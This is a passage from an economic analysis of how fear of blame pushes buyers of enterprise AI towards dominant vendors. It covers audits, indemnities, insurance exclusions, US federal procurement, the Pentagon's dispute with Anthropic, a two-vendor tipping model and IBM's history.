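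The effect disappeared when participants had to work out from figures that the preferred system was worse. The managers in Tingling and Parent's study also had figures, but many copied anyway, perhaps because a difference of five points out of 225 seemed too small to settle the matter. If so, a buyer who sees a clear difference in test results may be harder to sway than one who reads only a summary.

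Bellé and colleagues then interviewed some of the participants. The main reasons they gave for choosing the worse system were trust in whoever had recommended it, a guess that it must be better in some way the scenario had left out, and compatibility with existing standards. These sound more like learning and convenience than fear. But people have little to fear from a hypothetical choice, and people making real choices might not admit to being afraid.

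### Did Kodak start a wave of outsourcing?

The evidence from real contracts is older and disputed. In 1989 the photography company Eastman Kodak handed much of its computing to IBM and other outside firms. Many large companies outsourced their computing over the following years, and researchers asked whether Kodak had started the trend.

One way to study this is to fit curves to the number of firms that have outsourced over time. Let N be the number that have done so already and M the number that eventually will. The rate of new adoption depends on what influences the remaining firms:

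- external influence: p × (M − N)
- internal influence: q × N × (M − N)
- mixed influence: (p + q × N) × (M − N)

Here p is the strength of influence from outside sources, such as vendors and the press, and q is the strength of influence from earlier adopters. If only outside sources have influence, adoption is fastest at the start. If only earlier adopters do, adoption begins slowly, speeds up as there are more firms to imitate, and slows again when few firms are left to adopt.

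Loh and Venkatraman (1992), in *Diffusion of Information Technology Outsourcing*, fitted such models to a sample of US contracts and concluded that imitation was the main influence, especially after the Kodak deal. Hu, Saunders and Gebelt (1997), in *Diffusion of Information Systems Outsourcing*, studied 175 firms that had outsourced between January 1985 and January 1995. They found instead that mixed influence was dominant, and they found no evidence of a "Kodak effect".

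The later study is consistent with imitation, because a mixed model includes the influence of earlier adopters, but it is evidence against the idea that one famous customer can start a rush to outsource. Neither study can identify blame avoidance, since learning from earlier adopters and copying them to avoid blame would produce the same curve. Both also concern the decision to outsource, not the choice of supplier, and a firm could have copied Kodak by hiring one of IBM's rivals.

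### Consultancies, analysts and AI assistants

Organisations can also make the same choice without watching one another directly, because they may take advice from the same sources, some of which advise a great many buyers.

Consultancies are one such source. In early 2026 OpenAI announced partnerships with four large consulting firms, including McKinsey and Accenture. According to Tech Brew's *Enterprise on edge*, the firms would help to roll out Frontier, OpenAI's system for putting AI agents to work inside large organisations. A consultancy that has trained its staff on one system has a reason to recommend it to the next client. It can add that similar organisations recommend the system too, which buyers in the LinkedIn and Bain survey rated as a strong excuse. If the system fails, the client can also blame the consultancy. The partnerships show that consultancies are in a position to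 influence purchases this way, but not how many purchases they have changed. If consultancies work with several AI developers, they may steer clients towards a small group of vendors rather than a single one.

Analyst rankings can also lead organisations to choose the same suppliers. Research firms such as Gartner publish charts that single out the "leaders" among the vendors of a type of software. A buyer who has no time to test ten products can use a chart to learn about them, and can also show it to the board to justify the choice. Researchers could test whether the label itself affects sales by comparing vendors that only just qualified as leaders with vendors that only just missed. Their products should be about equally good, so a large gap in sales would suggest that the label made a difference. Researchers still couldn't tell from the gap whether buyers trusted the ranking or used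 it to protect themselves from blame. No such comparison seems to exist for AI vendors.

AI assistants could have a similar effect. If managers in a thousand organisations ask the same assistant to recommend a supplier, many may get the same answer. Assistants that write software can also influence the choice, because a busy developer whose program needs a database or a language model may keep whichever one the assistant used in its first draft.

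*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulated a freight market in which the buyers were AI agents. Fifty agents, built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, chose among twenty trucking companies every day for thirty days. On the first day, up to 76 percent of requests went to one company. Within each simulated market, the most common first choice was the same for all three developers' models. The agents judged the options in much the same way, so they agreed from the start without observing one another and without the run of purchases that a cascade needs.

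The most popular company varied from one simulated market to another, so loyalty to a particular brand is an unlikely explanation for the concentration. Concentration was also strong when every buyer used the same simple scoring formula, so it does not depend on anything peculiar to language models. The agents did not seem to be copying one another, because showing them how popular each company was had no clearly detectable effect on concentration. Splitting the buyers among the three developers' models did not clearly reduce concentration either, so an organisation that asks a second assistant for another opinion may get less independent advice than it expects.

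The agreement weakened as the simulation went on. The favourite ran out of capacity and raised its prices, and buyers turned to other companies, including newcomers with no ratings. A software vendor can usually take on many more customers before reaching its limit, so AI buyers would probably have less reason to switch, although a shortage of computing power could also push them towards other vendors.

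Ezaki and colleagues' agents had no careers to protect, so their agreement was not blame avoidance. But a manager who follows an assistant's advice could protect their career with the excuse that "the AI recommended it", especially if assistants elsewhere have recommended the same vendor.

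## How do audits, contracts, insurance and regulation make some vendors easier to defend?

A manager whose AI purchase goes wrong can defend it more easily with a completed security review, a certificate and a lawyer's approval on file than with only a good trial result. Large vendors can supply this paperwork at a lower cost per customer, because preparing it costs about the same however many customers use it. If a full set of certificates and standard answers costs $300,000 a year, a vendor with 10,000 customers spends $30 per customer, while a vendor with 20 customers spends $15,000.

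### An AI purchase and its approvals

Suppose the hospital that wants note-drafting software puts both products through its normal approvals. The first step is usually a security questionnaire, which can include hundreds of questions on topics such as encryption, backups and staff access. A large vendor has people whose job is to answer these questions, while a start-up may have to take engineers off product work to do it. The questionnaire can uncover risks, such as a vendor keeping recordings of patients longer than it needs to. But the vendor supplies the answers, and if nobody at the hospital checks them, the hospital can show little more than that it asked the questions.

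In a SOC 2 report, an outside accounting firm examines a vendor's security controls. Outside auditors also certify companies against ISO 27001 and ISO 42001, international standards for managing information security and AI. These audits do check how a company runs itself, but a vendor can pass them all and still sell software that leaves a drug out of a patient's notes. They also take time. The more demanding kind of SOC 2 report covers several months of operation, so a company can't have one in its first few months, however secure its product is.

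The hospital's lawyers then look at who may see patient data, whether the vendor may train models on it, and who pays if something goes wrong. This step deals with real risks and does not always favour the large vendor. A start-up eager for the contract may accept the hospital's terms, while a large vendor may offer only its own. The large vendor's advantage is that it will probably still exist, and have money, when the hospital wants to enforce a promise.

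A hospital's risk committee is likely to ask about a vendor's finances, its years in business and how many similar hospitals it serves. Finances matter because a vendor that goes bankrupt may leave the hospital without software. The number of similar customers is less informative than it looks, because after an information cascade, in which buyers follow earlier buyers, ninety references may rest on only two trials.

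After a hospital signs a contract with a vendor, an auditor may check that the file is complete. This can expose a manager who skipped the security review, but is unlikely to expose one who turned down a better product. The auditor can easily spot a missing form but would have to rerun the trial to discover that the hospital chose badly.

The trial is the best measure of the risk to patients, and a small vendor can get the best result, but the trial may be only one of many items on the scorecard.

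### Auditing by checklist in Chile

The best evidence that scrutiny changes what officials do comes from a Chilean study unrelated to AI. *Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2024) examines what happened to public bodies' purchases after the national comptroller audited them.

In 2011 and 2012 the comptroller gave each public body a score based largely on its size. Among medium-risk bodies, those just above certain cutoffs were 16 to 19 percentage points more likely to face an audit than those just below. The bodies did not know the scores existed, so they could not have tried to land on a particular side of a cutoff. Bodies just above and just below should therefore have been similar, and the audits probably caused any difference in their later purchases.

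Bodies just above the cutoffs put 7 to 9 percentage points less of their spending through public auctions, which any qualified firm can enter. They put 6 to 8 points more through direct contracts, where officials choose the supplier, even though the government had been urging them to do the opposite. Officials justified more than half of the extra direct contracting as an "emergency", which auditors find hard to check afterwards. The effect of an audit itself must be larger than these figures, because crossing a cutoff raised the chance of an audit by less than a fifth. The data are too weak to show how much larger. By the second year the effect had fallen by about half.

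To find out why officials moved away from auctions, Gerardino and colleagues persuaded the comptroller to audit 18 more bodies and record every check. Auditors made about 51 checks on the average auction and 19 on the average direct contract. They found about 4.5 infractions per auction and 1.8 per direct contract, and were twice as likely to mark an auction for a formal investigation as a direct contract. The gap in checks barely changed when the researchers controlled for purchase size and product type. An official who followed the government's advice and held an auction therefore gave auditors more chances to find a mistake.

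The researchers also surveyed 213 procurement officers in 2021 about the consequences of being responsible for an infraction. Fewer than 20 percent thought that dismissal, demotion or criminal penalties were very likely, but 66 percent said this of a reprimand from a supervisor. Seventy-three percent rated the overall consequences as at least as bad as losing 5 percent of their salary. So embarrassment and a reprimand may be enough to change how people buy, even where few expect to lose their jobs. The study is stronger evidence of blame avoidance than the experiments with hypothetical products because the contracts were real. The officers also said that audits took a median of only five hours of their time, so lack of time is unlikely to explain why they gave up auctions.

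The shift favoured suppliers that already sold to the same body. The chance that a contract went to a new supplier fell by 2 to 5 percentage points, from about 17 percent. But large firms' chance of winning also fell, by 5 to 7 points from about 30 percent, while small and local firms gained. Chile's tax authority counts a firm as large if its sales exceed about $4 million, so this finding is a poor guide to how technology giants would fare.

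Applied to AI, the study suggests that scrutiny helps whichever supplier the buyer already has. For many organisations that is the company that provides their office software or patient records system, and adding an AI feature to its contract may involve fewer steps than holding a new competition. For others it may be a small local firm. The study also suggests that extra approvals can backfire. The Chilean officials responded to scrutiny by choosing the procedure that left less to check, rather than by adding documentation, and managers who face a long AI review may likewise look for a purchase that avoids it.

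### Who pays when the AI goes wrong?

A vendor can be easier to defend if it promises in its contract to pay for certain losses. The best-known such promise in AI is the copyright indemnity, under which the vendor defends customers against third-party infringement claims and pays any damages. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all introduced or extended copyright indemnities for business customers between September 2023 and January 2024. The table summarizes their standard terms as of 2025.

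| Vendor | What the promise covers | Conditions and exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Output from its commercial Copilot products and from OpenAI models on its Azure cloud | The customer must keep the required filters and safeguards on |
| Google | Training data, and output from listed products | No cover for output if the customer disables or ignores filters or source citations |
| OpenAI | Training data and output, for API and business customers | No cover for output if the customer ignores filters, changes the output or combines it with other products |
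| Anthropic | Training data and output, for paid commercial use | No cover for claims that arise from changes to the output, from combining it with other technology or from patented inventions in it |

All four also exclude infringement that the customer knew or should have known about, and trademark claims over output used in trade. The four differ less from one another than from a start-up that makes the same promise with little money behind it. If a customer faces a $20 million claim and the start-up has $5 million, the customer may have to pay the other $15 million.

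For the hospital, though, the indemnity covers a risk that hardly exists, because few people would sue over the copyright in a medical note. It also may not cover notes that doctors have corrected, as they should, because some of the promises exclude claims that arise from changes to the output. A board may still find the indemnity reassuring, which makes the vendor easier to defend even though the hospital gains little. A publisher or an advertising agency would benefit much more.

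Insurers have been reducing their exposure to AI. Fenwick, a law firm, says that older policies often covered AI losses without mentioning AI, and that insurers are now addressing AI explicitly, more often to exclude it than to cover it. Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office (ISO) writes standard policy wording for US insurers, issued new exclusions for general liability policies in January 2026. According to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the forms define generative AI as a system trained on data that can create "content or responses", which would include note-drafting software. One form excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI.

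The exclusions are optional, and Jones Day (2026), another law firm, notes that cyber or property policies may still pay for some AI losses, such as the cost of a business interruption. But Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quotes a lawyer who had seen more and more insurers file to use them. According to the newsletter P&C Insurance Executive Intelligence, the insurer W. R. Berkley went further with an "absolute" exclusion that removes AI claims from policies that protect directors and officers and from errors-and-omissions policies, which pay when a firm's professional mistakes cost a client money.

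These exclusions apply to AI from any vendor, but they may still favor the largest ones. A customer without insurance has more reason to want a supplier that can pay for losses. Small vendors are also more likely to rely on errors-and-omissions insurance to back their promises, whereas a very large company can pay most claims itself. Directors who have lost their personal cover for AI claims have a new reason to ask whether a purchase will be easy to defend.

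Some insurers have started to cover AI failures. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian start-up, began offering policies through Lloyd's of London for losses from AI products that perform badly. If such insurers test a product before covering it, the policy could give a challenger to the large vendors an endorsement that doesn't depend on company size.

When AI causes a loss, the organisation using it bears much of that loss, whichever vendor it picks. Standard contracts often cap the vendor's liability at roughly what the customer paid over the previous year. If a hospital pays $200,000 a year and faulty AI notes cost it $3 million, such a cap would limit what it recovers from the vendor to about $200,000. Malpractice insurance might cover the rest, unless the insurer has excluded AI from the policy.

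The organisation also keeps most of the public blame. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave them wrong information about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Regulators also tend to hold the organisation using a system responsible, although some financial authorities can now oversee critical suppliers directly.

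Even if a well-known vendor's contract leaves the hospital with nearly all of the $3 million loss, the board may see the contract as evidence that the manager acted reasonably. In terms of the earlier model, the paperwork lowers the manager's blame much more than the organisation's loss.

### US federal buying

The US government has turned several of these checks into formal rules. Cloud services that hold federal data generally need authorisation under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which examines their security controls and continues to monitor them. Other agencies can reuse an authorisation, so getting the first one is the main hurdle, and a vendor that has it is much easier for the next agency to defend. FedRAMP tests security but doesn't assess whether a model gives good answers.

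A developer can also reach agencies through a company that already has clearance. Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's Claude models for national security users, has been available to the Pentagon through partner platforms since March 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Authorisation may therefore concentrate deployment among a few hosting companies more than among a few developers. FedRAMP also began a faster, more automated authorisation process in 2025, which should reduce the advantage of vendors that can withstand a long wait.

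M-25-22, an Office of Management and Budget memorandum from April 2025, is meant to keep agencies from becoming dependent on their AI vendors. It covers solicitations from October 2025 on and excludes national security systems. Agencies are to seek terms that let them move their data and models elsewhere, transfer knowledge to their staff and make prices clear. Vendors may not train public or commercial models on an agency's non-public data without its consent. Such terms lower switching costs, so an agency can change vendors more easily later, but they don't affect how easily an official can defend the first choice.

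The government's discount deals may make it harder for other vendors to compete. In 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole government, agreed to near-zero introductory prices with several AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic each charged a dollar, Google 47 cents and xAI 42 cents. An official who uses one of these deals can point to a government-wide agreement and a price that nobody will call wasteful. Federal rules also normally call for competing quotes only on much larger purchases, so a challenger without a deal may never get the chance to bid. By the time the full price applies, staff will have built their work around the product, and a contract term that lets the agency export its data won't change their habits. But the deals made several vendors defensible at once, which is better for competition than a single official choice.

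### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

By August 2025 Anthropic had about the strongest credentials an AI vendor could have. It held a Top Secret facility clearance, which had taken 18 months of vetting, and one of the highest FedRAMP authorisations. It also had a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million and a GSA deal covering all three branches of government. Even so, the government tried to exclude it from government work six months later.

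The dispute began when the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow its models "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a "supply chain risk" and that no military contractor could do business with it.

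The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day, and the GSA suspended it on the government's shared AI platform. The next day the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected a request to authorise a Claude model. None of the approvals Anthropic held protected the company, or would have protected an official who kept using Claude.

These agencies were obeying an order, which DiMaggio and Powell would call coercive pressure. Private customers had more choice, but more than a hundred companies contacted Anthropic with doubts about being associated with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its Food and Drug Administration work. This evidence came from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing harm, and the companies that enquired did not necessarily cancel. Some of the worry was also prudent, since a contractor that might lose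 its federal work has a sound business reason to change supplier.

Little in the court record suggests that Claude had become worse. Three days before the ban, Hegseth had told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities". The government later conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, but argued that it could not trust Anthropic. The court cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Mythos, a new Anthropic model, in April.

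The courts have disagreed about the exclusion, partly because the Pentagon relied on two different laws. In August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that one of the two designations, the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic were unlawful. It found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public, but said the Pentagon was free to choose another AI vendor.

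In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing tasks the Pentagon considered authorised. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed it as ongoing in November (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

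A government can therefore quickly make a leading vendor hard to defend, but this does not necessarily help small challengers. If three equal vendors serve a market and buyers drop one, splitting its business evenly between the other two, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index rises from 3,333 to 5,000. The episode may also have persuaded some contractors to keep a second supplier ready, which would reduce concentration. Nobody seems to have measured either effect.

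## When do many defensive choices tip a market towards one vendor?

Defensive purchases concentrate a market only if they favour the same vendor. They may well do so, because each purchase from the leader makes the next one easier to defend. Under some conditions, this feedback makes a small lead grow until one vendor has most of the market, which economists call tipping.

### A model of two vendors

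The model below is only an illustration, with invented numbers. It belongs to a family of models that Brock and Durlauf developed in *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions* (2001) to describe people who want to conform to what others do.

Vendors A and B sell similar AI products, and every year each organisation chooses between them afresh. A's share of last year's purchases is s. Either product fails with probability p, and a manager bears less blame for a failure if more organisations had bought the same product. The blame is b(1 − s) for a failure of A and b × s for a failure of B, so expected blame favours A by

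pb × s − pb × (1 − s) = pb(2s − 1)

This advantage is zero when the market is evenly split, and it reaches pb when everyone else has bought A.

Organisations also have different needs. Assume that their differences in taste follow a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve, with scale σ. The more buyers differ, the larger σ is. A's share next year is then

1 / (1 + exp(−(d + k(2s − 1))))

Here d is A's quality lead divided by σ, and k = pb/σ measures the strength of blame relative to taste. The quality lead, blame and taste are all measured by what the manager personally gains or loses. A manager who gets little of the organisation's gain cares little about which product fits it best, so σ is small and k is large.

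Suppose the two products are equally good, so d = 0. An even split then repeats every year, but it may not survive a small disturbance. Near an even split, each percentage point of share that A has above 50% this year becomes k/2 points next year. (The logistic curve has a slope of 1/4 at its midpoint, and k(2s − 1) rises by 2k for each unit of s.) A's lead therefore grows if k is above 2 and shrinks if k is below 2, which makes the even split stable in the second case.

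At k = 1, a vendor that starts with 55 percent of the market falls to 52.5 percent after one year and drifts back to 50. At k = 3, the same vendor grows to 57 percent after one year, 66 after three and 79 after five. It settles near 93 percent because the other 7 percent of buyers like B enough to buy it anyway.

| k | Managers who prefer B but would buy A if everyone else had | Long-run split at equal quality | How much better B must be to unseat an established A |
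|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 50–50 | any amount |
| 2.5 | 85% | 86–14 | 0.16σ |
| 3 | 91% | 93–7 | 0.42σ |
| 4 | 96% | 98–2 | 1.07σ |

A market tips only when the fear of failing alone is very strong compared with the differences between buyers' needs. At the tipping point of k = 2, about three-quarters of the managers who prefer B would give it up if everyone else had bought A. Blame matters more as products become more alike, because σ falls and k rises.

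Once a market has tipped, vendors' shares are a poor guide to their quality. If nobody feared blame, a challenger that was 0.42σ better would win 60 percent of sales. At k = 3, a challenger with almost that advantage has only about 21 percent. If it improves slightly more, the established vendor's share falls from 79 percent to about 4 percent over the following years. The old leader would then have to become 0.42σ better than the new one to win the market back.

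Below the tipping point, blame still magnifies the effect of quality differences on market share. A vendor that is better by half of σ would get 62 percent of the market without blame and 72 percent at k = 1. The market is more concentrated than tastes alone would make it, but the better vendor still has the larger share.

### Tipping without blame

The best-known model of tipping is about technologies that improve as more people adopt them. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) showed that chance events can lock an economy into one such technology, which may not be the efficient choice.

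Puffert illustrates the model with simple numbers in *Path Dependence*. Some buyers initially value A at 10 and B at 8, and the others value A at 8 and B at 10. Every ten purchases of a product raise its value to everyone by 1. Once A is more than 20 purchases ahead, even the buyers who initially preferred B value A more, so nobody buys B again.

If the two kinds of buyer are equally common and arrive in random order, one product locks in the market after a little over 400 purchases on average. If this happens at purchase 421, the leading product has 221 sales and the other has 200. A regulator looking at market shares would then see healthy competition, even though one product had already locked in the market.

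Blame and increasing returns have similar consequences for policy. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), which presents an earlier version of the increasing-returns model, shows that small subsidies fail to bring back a product that the market has shut out, while large ones can drive out the leader instead. In the blame model at k = 3, a subsidy worth less than 0.42σ to the manager would also fail to displace the leader.

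But in Arthur's model, late adopters benefit from following the majority because the product has become better for them, whereas defensive buying benefits the manager, and the organisation gets the same product it would have got if nobody else used it. The advantage that blame gives the leader also can't exceed pb, because no vendor can have more than the whole market, while returns to adoption may keep growing. Arthur found that two technologies can share a market if their returns level off.

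A large early customer can give a vendor the lead it needs to dominate a market. According to Cowan (1990), light-water nuclear reactors dominate their market despite being considered inferior, largely because the US Navy adopted them early for submarines. A defence ministry or a famous bank could have a similar effect in AI just by making a vendor look like a normal choice.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubted that markets stay locked in to inferior products when a remedy would be worth its cost. As Puffert explains, they argued that the owner of a better product could sell it below cost at first to win early adopters, then recover the money later. Puffert replies that buyers and sellers often can't foresee which product will turn out better.

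Discounts are also less persuasive to a manager who fears blame, because the savings go to the organisation rather than to the manager. If a manager feels only 5 percent of the organisation's gain, a challenger would have to offer $20 in savings to offset each dollar's worth of expected blame. Price competition should therefore be a weaker remedy for defensive buying than for Arthur's kind of lock-in.

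### Other causes of the same market shares

Several other forces can keep a leading vendor ahead, and all of them could be at work in AI.

Switching costs are what a customer must spend or lose to change supplier. A hospital that has trained its staff on one assistant and connected it to patient records would have to do both again for another. Such costs keep old customers but don't by themselves attract new ones. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, describes a "fat-cat" effect that can shrink a leader's share. When vendors must charge all customers the same price, one with many captive customers gains more by keeping its price high than by cutting it to win new ones. Fear of blame, by contrast, draws new buyers to the leader, because a larger share makes it safer to choose.

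Network effects arise when a product becomes more useful as others adopt it. They can be direct, as with telephones, or indirect, as when a popular type of computer attracts more software. Indirect effects seem more important for AI, since a popular vendor attracts more compatible tools and more consultants who know its products. Klemperer notes that buyers may even choose a low-quality product because each expects the others to choose it. To an outside observer, this behavior looks the same as blame avoidance.

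Economies of scale favour large vendors because training a model costs the same however many customers use it. In *Concentrating intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2025) identify significant economies of scale and scope in foundation models that may lead to more concentration. A leading vendor with this advantage can offer a lower price or a better product, and a manager who chooses that vendor for either reason is not being defensive.

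Bundling, or selling products together, can give an AI assistant in a popular office suite a large market share even if no manager has compared it with a rival.

These forces can also combine, because any benefit that grows in proportion to a vendor's share adds to k in the model. Suppose blame contributes 1 and network effects contribute 1.5. Neither would tip the market alone, but together they make k = 2.5, and one vendor ends up with 86 percent of the market. Removing either force would return the market to an even split, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the concentration is due to blame.

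Defensive managers may not need to be numerous either, if other forces have already brought the market close to tipping. If blame were the only force and k were 3 for the managers who feared it, they would have to make up more than two-thirds of buyers to tip the market. But Li, Kauffman and colleagues (2014), in *Externalities, Incentives and Strategic Complementarities*, modelled organisations that benefit from adopting the same technology as others, and found that incentive problems among a small minority could greatly change the outcome.

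Market-share data are poor evidence of why a market tipped towards one vendor. Scialla, Patriarca and colleagues (2026), in *A memory-based three-state model of competing technology adoption*, simulated users who take up a new product after enough encounters with it and drop products they rarely use. By varying a few details, such as how hard each product was to learn, they reproduced quick replacement of the old product, long coexistence, sudden replacement after a long delay, and lasting dominance by the old product. The model produced all these outcomes without including prices, strategic investment or blame.

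### What weakens the pull towards the leader?

Multi-homing, or using several competing suppliers, makes more than one vendor look normal. At k = 3, an even split becomes stable again if buyers who always divide their spending equally make up more than a third of the market. Buyers who give a second vendor only a small contract would have much less effect. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that more firms were using several AI models over time, but most still concentrated their use on one. They read this as experimentation rather than lasting reliance on several models. Multi-homing may become easier as organisations adopt software that routes requests among different models, a trend that *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) describes.

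The leader can also lose its dominance after a public failure, but only if buyers remember the failure for long enough. Suppose that k = 3 and a scandal makes buyers rate a leader with 93 percent of the market σ worse than its rival. Its share falls to 83 percent after one year, 73 percent after two and 59 percent after three. The leader recovers completely if buyers then forget the scandal, but if they remember it for a fourth year, its share drops to 38 percent and the rival takes over. The model may understate the damage, because a manager who buys from a vendor after a notorious failure can no longer claim that nobody saw the risk.

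The arithmetic is the same for a challenger that becomes better by σ. Its lead must last through several rounds of purchasing. That may be hard in AI, where Demirer and colleagues found frequent turnover among the leading models. A challenger that leads for six months may lose its advantage before most annual contracts come up for renewal. If the challenger were better by 3σ, however, the leader would fall below half in the first year.

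Defensive choices are also less likely to favour a single vendor if boards regard several vendors as equally safe. Buyers who fear blame would then choose from that group, but would pick among its members on taste and price. If four safe vendors split 93 percent of the market evenly, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would be about 2,200, compared with about 8,700 if one vendor had all 93 percent. The lower figure is still above the US threshold for a highly concentrated market, and challengers outside the group would do no better than before.

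Different vendors can also be the safe choice in different sectors. If managers look mainly to similar organisations, as the LinkedIn and Bain survey suggests, how safe a vendor seems depends on its share of the buyer's own sector. Hospitals could then tip towards vendor A and banks towards vendor B. If the two sectors were the same size, the overall market would look evenly split, although each sector would depend heavily on one vendor.

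### How to tell blame avoidance from its rivals

The best tests change the blame a manager would bear while leaving the organisation's costs and benefits the same. Blame avoidance predicts the following observations, and switching costs, network effects, economies of scale and bundling give no reason to expect them:

- Managers who bought from a challenger that failed lose jobs or promotions more often than managers whose dominant vendor failed just as badly.
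- Buyers pick the leader more often when researchers tell them, at random, that the board will learn who recommended the vendor. Compatibility and price are worth the same to the organisation whether or not the board knows.
- Owners who run their own firms buy from challengers more often than hired managers of similar firms, because an owner keeps the whole gain and answers to nobody.
- Within one organisation, the leader has a larger share of the purchases that boards and auditors examine than of equally important purchases that they don't.
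- Nervous buyers insist on a famous seller but don't mind when the seller switches to a little-known developer's model. Economies of scale in training give them no reason to care more about the name on the contract than about the model behind it.
- Disappointed customers stay with the leader even where leaving is cheap and nothing else ties them to it. This would also help to rule out an information cascade, since buyers who copied in order to learn should leave once they discover their mistake. Zhao, Tian and Xue (2020), in *Herding and Software Adoption*, used data on people who stopped using apps to study herding.
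- Challengers gain customers after an organisation promises not to punish managers who followed a sound selection process, even though no product or price has changed.

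## Did blame avoidance keep IBM and the large software vendors dominant?

IBM led the computer industry from the 1950s to the 1980s, and people have long attributed its dominance to fear of blame. That fear may well have helped IBM, but a detailed study of US government purchases gives more weight to compatibility, meaning that a new computer could run the programs a customer already had.

### Where the saying came from

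Barry Popik's *No one ever got fired for buying IBM/Microsoft/gold* collects dated examples of the saying. The earliest in print is from 1978, when the magazine *Mini-Micro Systems* called the idea "conventional wisdom". In 1985 a Dallas newspaper described it as a 20-year-old adage, which would date it to the mid-1960s, but the collection has no example from that decade.

IBM may not have coined the saying. According to IP Glossary's *No one ever got fired for buying IBM*, its salesmen allegedly used the line on customers who were considering a rival, but the company seems never to have advertised with it. The closest it came was "At IBM, we sell a good night's sleep." *In memorium* (Horsfall, 2018), a message to a computing mailing list, reports no hard evidence that IBM's longtime head Thomas J. Watson said it.

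The saying is good evidence that people in the industry thought buying from IBM was easy to defend, but weak evidence that managers bought from IBM for that reason, since those who chose it because it was the best option would have kept their jobs too. It also leaves out whether managers who bought from IBM's rivals did get fired.

IBM's salesmen could use the saying that nobody ever got fired for buying IBM to worry a customer, and IBM's rivals could use it to explain lost sales without admitting that their products were worse. An Wang, whose company competed with IBM, wrote of a "security blanket syndrome". A speaker in Michael Moritz's history of Apple gave both a defensive reason for buying IBM, that nobody had ever got fired for it, and a prudent one, that IBM was "goddamn thorough".

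### Fear, uncertainty and doubt

Fear, uncertainty and doubt, or FUD, is the sales tactic of making customers worry about a rival's product instead of showing that one's own is better. The phrase dates from the 1920s, but Gene Amdahl gave it its computing sense in 1975. Amdahl had been the chief architect of IBM's System/360 computers before leaving to found a company whose machines could run IBM's software. He said IBM's salespeople instilled FUD in customers who were considering an Amdahl machine.

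Amdahl's customers could keep their existing programs, so IBM's salespeople could not easily argue that switching would mean rewriting them. The salespeople could still raise doubts about Amdahl as a supplier. In the earlier model of a manager's choice, such doubts raise the failure rate the manager expects from the challenger. They may also raise the blame the manager would face for a failure, since the manager was warned.

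Amdahl competed with IBM and had an interest in describing its sales methods this way. Some warnings about IBM's rivals were also fair. General Electric and RCA both sold their computer businesses at the start of the 1970s, so customers had good reason to worry that a supplier might leave the industry.

### Other reasons to buy from IBM

For much of the 1960s and 1970s, IBM had by most estimates around 70 percent of the market for mainframes, the large central computers that ran payrolls and accounts. That share alone adds 4,900 points to the market's Herfindahl-Hirschman index, and US regulators now consider a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800.

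Compatibility was one reason IBM stayed dominant. In 1964 IBM announced System/360, a family of machines of different sizes that ran the same software. Customers who outgrew a small model could move to a larger one and keep their programs, while switching to most rivals meant rewriting them.

IBM also rented out most of its machines. Customers could return a computer that disappointed them, so IBM carried much of the risk of a bad choice. Rivals that wanted to offer the same terms had to pay to build the machines and then wait years for the rent to cover the cost.

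Service also contributed to IBM's dominance. The Jakarta Post's *Nobody ever got fired for buying from IBM* (2017) argues that IBM's products performed solidly but often lacked the latest innovations, and that the company succeeded by selling complete solutions. A buyer could prudently choose an older design because it came with good support.

The US Justice Department attributed IBM's dominance to anticompetitive conduct. In January 1969 it sued IBM for monopolising the computer market. It alleged, among other things, that IBM charged a single price for hardware, software and support, which made it hard for specialist firms to compete, and that IBM announced or priced some models to stop rivals from making sales. After a trial of more than six years, the department dropped the case in January 1982, calling it "without merit", so no court ruled on the allegations.

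Announcing a product early can exploit managers' fear of blame, because waiting for IBM's next model is easy to defend. But it can also persuade managers who don't fear blame, if the promised machine sounds better than the one a rival has ready.

### A test using federal purchases

All of these forces could have produced the same market share. Greenstein (1990), in *Did Installed Base Give an Incumbent Any (Measurable) Advantages*, tried to separate some of them using US federal agencies' purchases from 1972 to 1983. Most agencies used mainframes for much the same work as private firms did, but IBM did far worse with them. Greenstein's counts give these shares of the general-purpose systems in federal offices:

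| Year | IBM | Univac | Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 40% | 23% | 1% |
| 1975 | 38% | 25% | 1% |
| 1979 | 33% | 26% | 3% |
| 1983 | 28% | 24% | 10% |

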